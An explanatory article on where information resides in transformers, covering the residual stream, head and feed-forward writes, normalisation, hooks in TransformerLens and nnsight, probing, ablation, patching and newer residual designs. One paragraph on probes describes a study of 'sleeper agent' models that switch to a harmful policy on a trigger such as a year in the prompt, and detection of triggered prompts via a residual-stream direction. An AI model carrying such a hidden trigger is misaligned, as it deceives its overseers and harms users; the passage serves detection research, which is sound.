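# Where information resides in a transformer: the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs

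## What are the residual stream, attention outputs and feed-forward outputs?

A transformer language model is a neural network that takes text and gives a probability to every candidate for the next piece. To do this, it computes vectors, which are long lists of numbers, and three kinds recur at every stage. The residual stream is a running vector that the model keeps for each piece of the text. An attention output is the vector that an attention layer adds to the residual stream. A feed-forward output, or MLP output (for "multi-layer perceptron"), is the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which studies how trained networks compute their answers, read and alter all three to find where a model carries particular information, such as the sentiment of a review or the city where a landmark stands.

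The residual stream is the sum of a starting vector and the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers, so anything a layer contributes also ends up in the stream. This overlap is much of the reason it is hard to say where information resides.

### From text to prediction

The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion parameters, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, according to the configuration listed in *Text-Trained LLMs Can Zero-Shot Extrapolate PDE Dynamics* (2025). For each token, the model looks up a row in the embedding matrix, a large table of learned numbers. This row is the token's embedding, a vector of 4,096 numbers in Llama 3.1 8B, and it is the first value of the residual stream at that token's position. The token "bank" gets the same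 embedding in a sentence about rivers as in a sentence about loans, so any information that distinguishes the two meanings has to be added later.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers (many papers call them blocks), each consisting of an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. After the last one, the model multiplies the residual stream by a learned table called the unembedding matrix, which yields one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities, which are positive and sum to one. The prediction for the next token comes from the stream at the last position. To generate text, the model picks a token, appends it and runs again.

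A model with no layers could still predict the next token, but it could only learn which tokens tend to follow the current one, for instance that "Obama" often follows "Barack". It would need attention to use information from earlier tokens.

### The equations of a layer

Each layer changes the stream twice. Write $x_i^{\ell}$ for the residual stream at token position $i$ after layer $\ell$, so that $x_i^{0}$ is the embedding. The attention layer adds its output $a_i^{\ell}$, and the feed-forward layer then adds its output $m_i^{\ell}$:

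$$\tilde{x}_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell}$$

$$x_i^{\ell} = \tilde{x}_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the layer this way in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*. The intermediate state, $\tilde{x}_i^{\ell}$, has its own symbol because the feed-forward layer reads it rather than the state at the start of the layer, and so can respond to what attention has just added.

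An attention layer consists of several attention heads working in parallel. Each head computes, for the current position, a set of weights over that position and all earlier ones. It gets them by comparing a "query" vector from the current position with a "key" vector from each candidate position, and softmax makes the weights sum to one. The head then takes a "value" vector from each position, averages the value vectors with those weights, and multiplies the result by an output matrix. With $\alpha_{ij}$ for the weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$, the write of head $h$ is

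$$a_i^{\ell,h} = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W_O^{\ell,h} W_V^{\ell,h}\, x_j^{\ell-1}$$

and the attention output is the sum of these writes over the heads. Software usually computes it differently: it stacks the results of all heads and multiplies the stack by one big matrix. Cutting that matrix into one slice per head gives exactly the same vector, so treating the heads as separate contributors involves no approximation.

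The feed-forward layer multiplies the stream by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function $g$ to each resulting number, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$m_i^{\ell} = W_{\text{out}}^{\ell}\; g\!\left(W_{\text{in}}^{\ell}\, \tilde{x}_i^{\ell}\right)$$

Each number in the output of $g$ is the activation of one unit, or neuron. Each unit has a fixed vector, a column of $W_{\text{out}}$, and its activation sets how much of that vector is added to the stream. Llama models use a gated variant in which two input matrices together determine the activation, but the output is still a weighted sum of fixed vectors.

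The attention formula contains both $i$ and $j$, while the feed-forward formula contains only $i$, because attention is the only part of the model that moves information from one position to another. A feed-forward layer works on each token's vector separately. If the stream at the last token of a question contains information that could only have come from an earlier word, at least one attention head moved it there, possibly in several steps through other positions, and feed-forward layers may have changed it before or after it moved. Queries and keys determine the weights $\alpha_{ij}$, which set how much a head draws from each position, and the value and output matrices separately determine what it copies.

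### One sum over all the writes

Substituting each layer's equations into those of the next removes the intermediate states and leaves a single sum:

$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{0} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left( \sum_{h=1}^{H} a_i^{k,h} + m_i^{k} \right)$$

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives Llama 3.1 8B 32 layers with 32 heads each. The final stream at any position is therefore the sum of 1,057 vectors of 4,096 numbers each: 1,024 head writes, 32 feed-forward writes and one embedding. After layer 16, the sum has 529 terms. Each feed-forward layer has 14,336 units, so the feed-forward writes can be split further into 458,752 unit writes over the whole model. Groups of four heads share their keys and values to save memory, but each head has its own queries and its own slice of the output matrix, so the number of head writes does not change. Some older models, such as GPT-2, start the stream with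 a second vector that encodes the token's position. Llama encodes position in the queries and keys instead, so the embedding is the only starting term.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a 2021 Anthropic paper by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, popularised this view of the transformer. They described the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself, which layers read from through a linear map and write to by adding a vector. They did not claim the mathematics was new, and they traced the design to earlier architectures such as highway networks and residual networks. They analysed only toy models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers, because they said they had had much less success in understanding feed-forward layers. The sum holds in a model of any size because it is only algebra, but whether a large model's behaviour can be understood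 by examining each write separately is an empirical question.

Because layers only add to the residual stream, whatever a component writes stays there until a later component cancels it by writing its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of such deletion in feed-forward units whose output vectors pointed almost opposite to the direction they read, and in heads that attended mainly to the present token and wrote back a roughly negated copy of what they read. They suggested that models need to delete information because space in the stream is scarce. By layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, the feed-forward units outnumber the stream's dimensions by 56 to one, and all of them write into the same 4,096 numbers. A single head can write only within a subspace of at most 128 dimensions, the width of the head, so two heads can write to the same stream with little or no overlap.

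Adding also loses information, because different writes can give the same total, as 3 + 4 and 9 − 2 both give 7. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, make this point formally. The stream keeps only the sum of the writes, so no method that reads only the stream can recover them separately. Later layers can't recover them either. If two different sets of writes produced the same stream at every position, everything downstream would run identically. A researcher can get the separate writes by recording each one as a component makes it, with a small piece of code called a hook. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, relies on the fact that the vector arriving at any head or unit is exactly the embedding plus the writes of identifiable earlier components.

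Some architectures depart from the standard layer. In Google's PaLM, the feed-forward layer reads the same state as the attention layer instead of the state after attention, but both still add their outputs to the residual stream, so the sum keeps the same form. Mixture-of-experts layers, which send each token through a few of many feed-forward networks, also keep this form. Liang and colleagues leave open whether it holds for newer designs that keep several parallel streams, weight earlier layers by depth or share keys and values across layers.

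### Components read a normalised copy

The formulas for heads and units leave out one step. Before an attention or feed-forward layer uses the stream, the model rescales a copy of it, and it does so once more before the final readout. Llama models use a method called RMSNorm, which divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each entry by a learned constant $\gamma$:

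$$N(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{d}\sum_{n=1}^{d} x_n^2}}$$

Here $d$ is 4,096 and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. Software adds a tiny constant under the root to avoid dividing by zero. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average of the entries before scaling. The layer adds its output to the original, unscaled vector, so the stream is still exactly the sum of the writes.

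Normalisation changes how much a given write affects the components that read the stream. Doubling the whole stream leaves the normalised copy practically unchanged, so components respond to the stream's direction and hardly at all to its length. A write of fixed size makes up a smaller share of a long stream than of a short one, and the divisor depends on all the writes together. Elhage and colleagues handle this by merging the learned constants into the neighbouring weight matrices and treating the divisor as a factor that reweights the contributions passing through that normalisation layer. For a fixed input, the factor is a fixed number, so the contributions still add. They acknowledge that this makes contributions passing through different normalisation layers harder to compare.

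The earliest transformers normalised the running vector after each addition. This rescales the vector, so the residual stream in those models is not a plain sum of writes. Ferrando and colleagues note that modern models consistently normalise before each attention or feed-forward layer instead.

### Directions, probes, ablation and patching

The architecture doesn't give meaning to the individual numbers of the residual stream. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weight matrices to match, and get the same model. Researchers therefore look for meaning in directions. A concept direction is a direction in activation space along which vectors differ depending on whether a concept is present. The simplest way to estimate one is to average the vectors from texts that have the concept and subtract the average of the vectors from texts that lack it. The dot product of a new vector with this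 direction then measures how strongly the concept shows up. The idea that models represent concepts as directions is a useful approximation in some settings, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), but researchers have also found representations that a single direction describes badly.

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on a model's internal vectors to predict a concept. It computes its prediction by multiplying the vector by learned weights and adding a constant. If it predicts well on new examples, the concept is linearly decodable from the vector. The model may still not use the concept, because a vector can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later component reads. A failed probe doesn't show that the concept is absent, since it may be present in a form that a linear classifier cannot detect.

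The survey recounts a study by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) of "sleeper agent" models, which behave normally until a trigger, such as a certain year in the prompt, sets off a harmful policy. They built a direction from pairs of short dialogues in which the assistant answers yes or no to whether it is doing something dangerous. In the residual stream, that direction separated triggered from ordinary prompts with an AUROC above 99% (AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one). This is accurate enough for an alarm, but it does not establish that the model uses the direction when it misbehaves.

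To learn what a model uses, one has to intervene. Ablation removes a component's write, or replaces it with a neutral value such as its average, and measures what changes. When Wang ablated one group of attention heads whose weights fitted together closely, the model lost 94.7% of its ability to copy a pattern from earlier in the text. Researchers can also remove a single direction $w$ from a vector $x$ and leave the rest of the vector alone:

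$$x' = x - \frac{x \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

If removing the information lowers performance, that is evidence that the model needed it, provided that the removal took out nothing else. If performance holds up, the result is inconclusive, because a second copy elsewhere or another route through the model may have compensated.

Activation patching replaces an internal vector with the one from another input and measures the effect. The researcher runs the model on a text that has the property of interest and saves a vector at a chosen layer and position. The researcher then runs the model on a text without the property, replacing the vector at that point with the saved one. If the answer shifts towards the one for the first text, the saved vector carried information that the model uses. The result applies to the chosen layer, component and position, and other choices can give different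 results.

### Four meanings of "resides"

When people say that information resides somewhere in a model, they can mean that a probe can decode it from a vector there, that a component there wrote it, that a component's weights store it, or that later computation uses it. Some of these claims can be true while others are false, even in a very simple case.

In a simplified example, a model with 32 layers receives the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of", where "Colosseum" is a single token. Real models are messier. At the position of "Colosseum", the feed-forward network in layer 6 responds to the name and writes a direction that stands for Rome. In layer 18, an attention head at the position of "of" attends to "Colosseum" and copies that direction to its own position. The readout turns it into a high score for the token "Rome". Nothing erases the direction at either position, and only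 that head and the readout respond to it.

| Claim about "Rome" | Where it is true in this case | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode it | The stream at "Colosseum" from layer 6 to the end, and the stream at "of" from layer 18 to the end | Probe accuracy on new examples |
| A component wrote it | Feed-forward layer 6 at "Colosseum"; the head in layer 18 at "of" | The separate write of each component |
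| A component's weights store it | Feed-forward layer 6 only | Behaviour of the component over many inputs; edits to its weights |
| Later computation uses it | The stream at "Colosseum" until layer 18 reads it, and the stream at "of" from layer 18 to the readout | Ablation and patching |

A probe can easily decode "Rome" from the residual stream at "Colosseum" after layer 25. Replacing that vector with the one from a prompt about the Parthenon does not change the model's answer, because the only head that uses this information has already read it in layer 18. That head writes "Rome" at the position from which the model answers, so ablating it would ruin the answer. However, its weights contain no fact about the Colosseum, and it would carry "Athens" just as readily in a prompt about the Parthenon.

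Claims about storage also differ from the others because they concern weights, which stay the same for every prompt, while the others concern the vectors of a particular run. Evidence from weights alone is therefore limited. Wang states that his own map of which components could read which others shows the channels that the weights permit, not what passes through them on a given input.

A probe might decode the city at the "Colosseum" position before layer 6 has run. The embedding identifies the landmark, and if the Colosseum was in the probe's training examples, the probe can learn the link to Rome by itself. The city can then be computed from the vector, even though the model has not yet computed it. Testing the probe on landmarks absent from its training set guards against this.

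Real models also tend to have more than one way to reach an answer. If a second feed-forward layer wrote the same direction a few layers later, ablating layer 6 might leave the answer intact, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that layer 6 held nothing of interest. A researcher could just as easily find one pathway and overlook the others. Barez and colleagues give the example of a finding that a certain feed-forward layer retrieves factual knowledge about Paris, which may correctly identify a pathway that affects the output but miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

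## How do hooks read and change these vectors in a running model?

A model normally returns only its logits, and the software discards the intermediate vectors once later layers have used them. A hook is a function that a researcher attaches to a named point in the model. On every run, the software passes the vector at that point to the function, which can save a copy or return a different vector for the model to use instead. The weights and the model's own code stay the same.

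### Forward hooks in PyTorch

Most open models run in PyTorch, a library that builds a network as a tree of modules. The whole model is a module, and so are each layer, the attention part of a layer and the individual matrices. Each module has a `forward` function that turns an input into an output. A forward hook on one attention module works like this:

1. The researcher writes a function that takes the module, its input and its output, and registers it on the module. PyTorch returns a handle.
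2. The model runs as usual until the attention module has computed its output.
3. PyTorch calls the researcher's function with that output. If the function returns nothing, the output goes on unchanged. If it returns a vector, that vector takes the output's place.
4. The rest of the model runs on the result.
5. The researcher removes the hook through the handle.

These rules come from PyTorch's documentation for *torch.nn.modules.module.register_module_forward_hook*, a variant that attaches the function to every module at once. PyTorch also has pre-hooks, which run before a module and can change its input.

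PyTorch hooks can only access what enters and leaves a module. This includes the attention output, the feed-forward output, and the residual stream at the start and end of a layer. Between attention and feed-forward, the stream is usually the result of a plain addition inside the layer's code, so no module outputs it, but a pre-hook on the second normalisation can read it as an input. If that pre-hook returns a replacement, the feed-forward layer's input changes but the stream does not, because the layer typically keeps the original vector and later adds the feed-forward output to it. Adding the desired change to the attention output instead affects both, because the layer adds that output to the stream before the second normalisation.

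### The named points of TransformerLens

Neel Nanda created the open-source library TransformerLens for this kind of work. It places a "HookPoint" at each position of interest. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes a HookPoint as a module that passes its input through unchanged unless someone attaches a function. Each HookPoint has a text name, such as `blocks.5.hook_resid_post`. The table follows the order of computation within a layer, and its shapes come from TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/ActivationCache.py* (2026).

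| Name after `blocks.5.` | What it holds | Shape | Numbers per token in Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| `hook_resid_pre` | Residual stream entering the layer | batch, position, stream width | 4,096 |
| `attn.hook_z` | Each head's weighted average of value vectors, before the output matrix | batch, position, head, head width | 32 × 128 |
| `hook_attn_out` | Attention output | batch, position, stream width | 4,096 |
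| `hook_resid_mid` | Residual stream after attention | batch, position, stream width | 4,096 |
| `mlp.hook_post` | Activations of the feed-forward units | batch, position, number of units | 14,336 |
| `hook_mlp_out` | Feed-forward output | batch, position, stream width | 4,096 |
| `hook_resid_post` | Residual stream leaving the layer | batch, position, stream width | 4,096 |

The batch is the set of texts the model processes together. The library counts layers from zero, so `blocks.5` is the sixth layer, or $\ell = 6$ in the equations above. The stream leaving one layer enters the next unchanged, so `blocks.5.hook_resid_post` and `blocks.6.hook_resid_pre` hold the same vector.

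The code below saves the vectors of one layer of GPT-2, checks that they add up, and then replaces the feed-forward output at the last token with the one from another prompt.

```python
import torch
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge

model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2", device="cpu")
model.enable_compatibility_mode(no_processing=True)  # old names, original weights

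rome = "The Colosseum is in the city of"
athens = "The Parthenon is in the city of"
logits, cache = model.run_with_cache(rome)

pre  = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_pre"]    # stream entering the layer
attn = cache["blocks.5.hook_attn_out"]     # attention output
mlp  = cache["blocks.5.hook_mlp_out"]      # feed-forward output
post = cache["blocks.5.hook_resid_post"]   # stream leaving the layer
print(torch.allclose(pre + attn + mlp, post, atol=1e-3))   # should be True

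_, other = model.run_with_cache(athens)
donor = other["blocks.5.hook_mlp_out"][:, -1, :]

def replace_last(vector, hook):
    vector = vector.clone()
    vector[:, -1, :] = donor
    return vector

patched = model.run_with_hooks(
    rome, fwd_hooks=[("blocks.5.hook_mlp_out", replace_last)])
print((patched - logits)[0, -1].abs().max())   # largest change in any logit
```

The code matches the two prompts only at the last position because they may contain different numbers of tokens. The replacement changes the stream at that position from layer 5 onwards, and later layers compute their outputs from the changed stream. Earlier positions stay the same because each position attends only to itself and the positions before it. The vectors in `cache` also stay the same because they were saved during the first run. To see how the replacement affected a later layer, the researcher has to save that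 layer's vectors again during the patched run.

Replacing `hook_resid_post` instead would swap in everything that the embedding and the first six layers had contributed at that position, so the test could no longer isolate the effect of one feed-forward layer.

The function `run_with_hooks` removes its hooks when it finishes. Hooks that a researcher adds by hand stay until someone calls `remove_all_hook_fns()`, and that call leaves permanent hooks in place unless the researcher asks to remove them too. An ablation hook left in by mistake can therefore spoil every later experiment in the same session without causing an error. Saving vectors can also take a lot of memory. For 1,000 tokens in Llama 3.1 8B, saving the stream after all 32 layers takes about 262 megabytes at 16 bits per number, and saving the feed-forward activations takes about 918. Researchers can reduce this by filtering on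 hook names to save only the vectors they need.

### TransformerLens 3 and nnsight

Before version 3.0, TransformerLens reimplemented every supported architecture inside one class, `HookedTransformer`, so each new architecture took a lot of work and any difference from the original was a possible bug. Version 3.0, which Larson (2026) announced in April in *TransformerLens 3.0*, introduced `TransformerBridge`. This class keeps the implementation from Hugging Face, the main repository of open models, and adds hook points around its parts. TransformerLens now lists more than 9,000 models in over 50 architecture families. The old class still works in version 3, but the maintainers intend to remove it in the next major version.

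The bridge also has new names, such as `blocks.5.hook_in` for the stream entering a layer and `blocks.5.hook_out` for the stream leaving it. The project's documentation is inconsistent on whether the old names need the compatibility mode, so the code above turns it on. The documentation is also inconsistent on the new name `attn.hook_out`. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* matches it with both the attention output and the stream after attention, which differ by the incoming stream. The alias table in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.block module* matches it with the attention output only, and takes the stream after attention from the input of the second normalisation.

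The main alternative is nnsight, now at version 0.8.4. The researcher opens a `with model.trace(...)` block and writes ordinary Python that reads or assigns a module's `.output`, instead of registering functions. nnsight runs each read or assignment when the model computes that output. The same code can run on the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service for interventions on large, preloaded models, so researchers can study models too big for their own hardware.

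In nnsight, a GPT-2 layer's output is the residual stream leaving that layer, because the layer's module returns the stream. The library's introductory example sets the first layer's output to zero, which removes the embedding along with what the layer added. Zeroing the outputs of the layer's attention and feed-forward modules instead removes only what the layer added.

### Choices that change the result

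**Token position.** A hook saves a vector for every token, so a study has to pick one position or combine several. The residual stream is a sum of writes, so its average over tokens equals the sum of the averaged writes. But averaging can hide a local signal. If only one token in 50 carries a concept direction, averaging shrinks that signal 50-fold. Position numbers can also differ between libraries. In a TransformerLens example, the six words "Why did the chicken cross the" give seven positions because the library adds a start-of-text token by default. The nnsight example "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" gives ten positions for ten tokens. Position 4 would therefore be a different token in each library.

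In Llama 3.1 8B, the stacked head values at `attn.hook_z`, before the output matrix, have as many numbers as the stream (4,096), but their coordinates don't correspond to the stream's. The first 128 belong to the first head, and multiplying them by that head's slice of the output matrix gives the vector the head adds to the stream. Setting one head's values to zero at this hook removes exactly what that head adds. If the full output matrix is invertible, the stacked head values and the attention output contain the same information, and a linear probe can in principle do equally well on either.

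The feed-forward output matrix maps 14,336 activations to 4,096 numbers, so at least 10,240 dimensions of variation in the activations don't affect the output. A probe on the activations (`mlp.hook_post`) can therefore detect differences that don't reach the layer's output. Researchers also train feature dictionaries at several hook points, and a dictionary trained at one doesn't fit the vectors at another.

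**Processed weights.** The old `HookedTransformer` rewrote a model's weights when loading it. It merged the learned constants of each normalisation into the next matrix, and in models with LayerNorm it removed the average entry from every write, since LayerNorm subtracts that average anyway. The predicted probabilities don't change, but the saved vectors do. Another step moved a constant out of the value vectors. If every value vector contains the constant $b_V$, then so does the head's output, because the attention weights sum to one:

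$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}\,(v_j + b_V) = \sum_j \alpha_{ij}\, v_j + b_V$$

The library can therefore add the constant's effect once, after the output matrix. This step changes `attn.hook_z` but not the attention output. According to TransformerLens, the bridge applies none of these steps unless the researcher turns them on. A concept direction or dictionary made with the old defaults may not match vectors from the bridge, even with the same model and hook name.

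The effect of adding a vector to the residual stream depends on the length of the vector already there. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles turns a stream vector of length 100 by about 6 degrees, but one of length 20 by about 27 degrees. Later components respond mainly to direction, so the same addition is a much stronger intervention on the shorter vector. Steering experiments that compare layers need to account for this. Length also affects probes whose training penalises large weights, because a probe on shorter vectors needs larger weights to make the same prediction. Rescaling the vectors to a common length first makes the comparison fairer, but discards any information in their length.

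### Where the same name means something else

Some models, such as PaLM, run attention and feed-forward in parallel. TransformerLens lists GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, Pythia, Phi, Cohere, CodeGen and some versions of Falcon as parallel models. They have no intermediate residual stream between attention and feed-forward, so `hook_resid_mid` doesn't exist. The addition check still works, but a change to the attention output can't affect the feed-forward output of the same layer. The same patching experiment therefore tests different pathways in Pythia than in GPT-2.

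Google's Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the output of each attention and feed-forward layer before adding it to the stream, as well as normalising the input. The vector that leaves the attention module is then not the one that enters the sum. With $r$ for the root mean square of the attention output, and leaving out the tiny constant, the model adds

$$N\!\left(\sum_h a^h\right) = \sum_h \frac{\gamma \odot a^h}{r}$$

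Each head still has a well-defined write, but all heads share the divisor $r$, so ablating one head changes $r$ and rescales the writes of the others. Doubling the attention output before this normalisation has almost no effect, while doubling it afterwards doubles what enters the stream. In TransformerLens, a model's definition can point `hook_attn_out` at the normalised vector instead of the raw one. The addition check shows which of the two a hook returns, because the sum is correct only with the normalised vectors.

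In mixture-of-experts models, a small router picks the feed-forward networks, or experts, that process each token. `hook_mlp_out` can still record their combined output, but the hidden units that produce it vary from token to token. If two tokens go to different experts, their activations have no units in common, so averaging them unit by unit is meaningless. Routing also makes the layer sensitive to small numerical differences, which can change the expert a token goes to. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports tests on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, at half precision. The standard deviation of the absolute error in the logits was about 0.002, which is higher than usual, and *Special Cases* recommends leaving the weights unprocessed or using higher precision. A small intervention could also change which experts are chosen, so its effect need not grow smoothly with its size.

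### Hyper-connections

Some newer designs keep several residual streams for each token. In layers that use one such design, AltUp, `hook_in` and `hook_out` return the whole stack of streams, while `hook_resid_pre` and `hook_resid_post` return only the active one, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.altup_block module*.

Hyper-connections also use several streams and learn how to mix them. Let the rows of $X_\ell$ be the $n$ streams at one token, and let $F_\ell$ be an attention or feed-forward layer. In the manifold-constrained version, the update is

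$$X_{\ell+1} = H_{\text{res}}\, X_\ell + H_{\text{post}}^{\top}\, F_\ell\!\left(H_{\text{pre}}\, X_\ell\right)$$

$H_{\text{pre}}$ combines the streams into the layer's input vector, $H_{\text{post}}$ sets how much of the layer's output goes to each stream, and $H_{\text{res}}$ mixes the existing streams. "The residual stream" could therefore mean one stream, all of them side by side, or the combined input to a layer. A probe may give different results on each.

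Something of the plain sum survives. The constraint makes every row and column of $H_{\text{res}}$ sum to one, so mixing moves material between streams without changing their total. Adding up the rows of the equation gives

$$s_{\ell+1} = s_\ell + c_\ell\, F_\ell\!\left(H_{\text{pre}}\, X_\ell\right)$$

where $s_\ell$ is the total of all streams and $c_\ell$ is the sum of the entries of $H_{\text{post}}$. The total is therefore a weighted sum of writes. However, layers don't read the total. They read their own combinations, so a write's influence depends on which streams it entered and how later layers mixed them.

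In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a model of this type with 781 million parameters and four streams, numbered 0 to 3. They ran it normally and saved the streams. They then froze the mixing matrices, so that the model couldn't reroute information around missing streams, and set two streams to zero at one layer. They measured how far this moved the predicted probabilities using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. They then restored one of the two streams from the saved run and calculated how much of the divergence disappeared. The table gives averages over layers.

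| Streams set to zero | Recovery from restoring the lower-numbered stream | Recovery from restoring the higher-numbered stream |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

In every pair, restoring stream 1 helped less than restoring its partner. Peng and colleagues also compared the streams with a similarity index and found that, in the middle layers, the streams formed two groups with similar representations. Similarity didn't predict how much each stream mattered, which is a good reason not to infer a stream's role from its geometry alone.

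They interpret the high recovery from restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 as redundancy. The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they look, because for small disturbances KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. If two streams each carried half of the same signal, losing both would increase the divergence about four times as much as losing one, and restoring either would recover about 75% even though neither held a spare copy. The disturbances in the experiment weren't always small, so this is only a rough benchmark, but most of the recoveries lie fairly close to it. The model was also weak. It passed the knowledge check on only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts, so they measured changes in the whole distribution instead of correct answers.

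### Attention residuals

Attention residuals drop the fixed sum altogether. Each layer computes its own weighted average of the earlier outputs, as Su (2026), in *Low-Rank Attention Residuals*, sets out. Let $o_0$ be the embedding and $o_i$ the output of the $i$-th attention or feed-forward layer. At reading point $t$, the model computes

$$h_t = \sum_{i<t} \alpha_{t,i}\, o_i, \qquad \alpha_{t,i} = \operatorname{softmax}_i\!\left(q_t \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(o_i)\right)$$

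In an ordinary transformer, every coefficient is 1. Here the coefficients sum to 1 and differ between reading points. The query $q_t$ is the same for all inputs, but the outputs $o_i$ vary with the text, so the coefficients do too. A later layer can give an earlier write a coefficient near 0, without any component having to cancel it, and a layer after that can use it again.

Kimi K3, a large open-weight model, already uses this design and groups its 93 layers into eight blocks. Outputs within a block add up as usual, and the learned weights apply to the block totals, so each reading point combines at most nine sources, including the embedding. To measure what a write contributed to the prediction, a researcher also needs the weight of its block at the final readout. In Su's smaller models with eight blocks, the final readout used the equivalent of only 3.6 equally weighted sources.

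Hooks can still record each layer's output, but changing one output also changes its weight and the weights of all the other outputs. Saving the weights from a normal run and holding them fixed would separate the effect of the changed output from the effect of the changed weights. Peng and colleagues froze their mixing matrices in a similar way.

Su's own proposal computes the weights from only the last $r$ entries of each output but still averages whole vectors. Compared with standard attention residuals, this lowered the validation loss from 2.800 to 2.780 in a model with 1 billion parameters and from 2.738 to 2.706 in one with 4 billion. These gains are small and come from one training run per model. The proposal is more interesting for interpretability, because it gives individual coordinates a fixed role. Unlike in an ordinary transformer, a rotation that mixes the last $r$ entries with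 the rest would change how the model weights its sources. Changing only the other entries doesn't affect the weights at that reading point, so the immediate effect is the change multiplied by $\alpha_{t,i}$.

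## From which of the three can a concept be decoded most accurately?

A researcher can train the same kind of probe on one layer's attention output, feed-forward output and residual stream, and compare the accuracies. The residual stream scores highest in most of the comparisons below, but an attention output scores slightly higher in some. These rankings are weaker evidence about where a concept resides than they appear, because the three vectors overlap and the scores depend heavily on the probe.

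### Word relations in three models

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, tested whether a probe could identify the relation between two words from each of the three vectors. From WordNet, a database of English words grouped by meaning, they drew 1,000 pairs for each of four relations and 1,000 unrelated pairs. They put every pair into three neutral sentences, such as "The word A relates to B", for a total of 15,000 instances. They used Pythia-70M (six layers), GPT-2 (12 layers) and Llama 3.1 8B (32 layers).

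At each layer, they recorded the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream leaving the layer, and averaged each over all tokens of the sentence. They then gave every coordinate the same mean and spread, so the different lengths of the three vectors should matter little, and trained a linear probe to choose among the five classes. No word appeared in both the training and the test pairs, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising words. The table shows the probe's accuracy on the residual stream, compared with 0.20 for guessing.

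| Relation | Example | Pythia-70M, mean over layers | GPT-2, mean over layers | Llama 3.1 8B, mean over layers | Llama 3.1 8B, best layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | happy, joyful | 0.46 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Antonym | happy, sad | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Hypernym (more general) | dog, animal | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.75 |
| Hyponym (more specific) | dog, beagle | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
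| Unrelated | dog, table | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.93 |

Probes on the residual stream scored highest overall, with feed-forward outputs slightly behind. Feed-forward outputs beat attention outputs by a modest margin in Llama 3.1 8B, but the two were mostly level in the smaller models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2. The stream's lead was largest for synonyms and small or absent for hypernyms and antonyms. For hyponyms, attention outputs beat the stream in both smaller models but not in Llama. Small differences in score should be treated with caution because the roughly 3,000 test instances come from only about 1,000 different pairs, each used in three sentences.

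The probe recognised unrelated pairs in Llama more accurately than any relation except antonymy. Diera and Scherp's numbers for GPT-2 and Llama contradict their statement that accuracy on unrelated pairs stays below accuracy on most of the relations. Unrelated pairs are a fifth class with a correct answer, and the probe can recognise them if the vectors encode whether two words are related. High accuracy on them is therefore not a sign of memorisation, as it would be if the labels were random. Including them does make the task easier, but a probe that detected only relatedness would have to guess among the four relations and would get 25% of each right, far below the 66% to 91% in Llama.

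Averaging over tokens affects the results more. "The word dog relates to animal" and "The word animal relates to dog" contain the same tokens, so their average embeddings are identical. Any difference between the two averages must come from attention, which lets the second word's vector depend on the first. The second word comes last in both sentences, so only its vector can carry information about how the two words relate, and averaging dilutes it. The experiment compares sentence averages, so a comparison at the last token could turn out differently.

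A test with reversed word order suggests that some information about direction survives. Diera and Scherp swapped the words in each pair and inverted the label, so that a hypernym pair became a hyponym pair. In Llama, accuracy fell from 0.88 to 0.81 for hypernyms and from 0.89 to 0.65 for hyponyms. A probe that ignored word order would give both versions of a pair the same answer and be right about at most one, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 1. Here they add up to 1.69 for hypernyms and 1.54 for hyponyms. This is a rough check, because the best layer often differed between the two tests. The large drop for hyponyms still suggests that the probe relied partly on which words appeared, regardless of their order.

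The probes were also sensitive to wording. Accuracy averaged over layers fell from 0.72 to 0.47 on a sentence type the probes were not trained on, although the best layer still reached 0.92. On the word pair alone, the average was 0.55 and the best layer reached 0.74. Comparing vectors by their best layer can therefore hide how sensitive most of the probes are to wording.

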